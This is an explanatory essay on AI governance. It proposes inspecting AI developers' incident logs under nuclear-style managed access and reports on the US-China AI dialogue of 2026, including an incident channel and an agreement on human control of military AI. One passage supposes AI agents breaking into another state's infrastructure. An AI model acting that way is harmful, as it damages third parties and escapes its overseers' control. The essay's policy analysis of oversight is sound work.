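AI assessments could borrow one nuclear practice without a treaty. Under the additional protocol, a country may cover up commercially sensitive equipment during a visit as long as inspectors can still answer their question. AI developers worry that outsiders will leak their models or methods, so a small international team could examine their incident logs under similar rules, without taking copies. The team would then publish its judgment and a list of what the company had refused to show. The company should have no power to block the judgment. OpenAI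 had the legal power to block part of METR's report.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China, which any AI treaty would need, agreed to talk. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. China's version, quoted beside the American one in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "AI" throughout. The first session had already taken place that month as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

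Nothing the US and Chinese governments have published commits either to sharing evidence. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that they have not specified which incidents would justify using their communication channel or what information each side would pass on. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful, since governments that test models the same way can at least understand each other's results. But sharing methods would not require them to share results, and neither side has offered to let the other examine an unreleased model.

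Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In public, Xi said more broadly that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

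The two sides had set the next session for November 27, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither side seems to have published an account of what they exchanged.

The United States and China would need evidence soonest in the incident channel. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could assure the other that a break-in to its infrastructure by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A phone call would not be enough, because an attacker would also call it an accident. The caller would need to hand over something the other side could check, such as the agents' logs or the instructions their developer gave them.

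In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two sides would also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He also thought the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information. China does not regard the bilateral talks as a substitute for a wider body. Its foreign ministry says the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), although the UN panel cannot currently receive secret information from either country.
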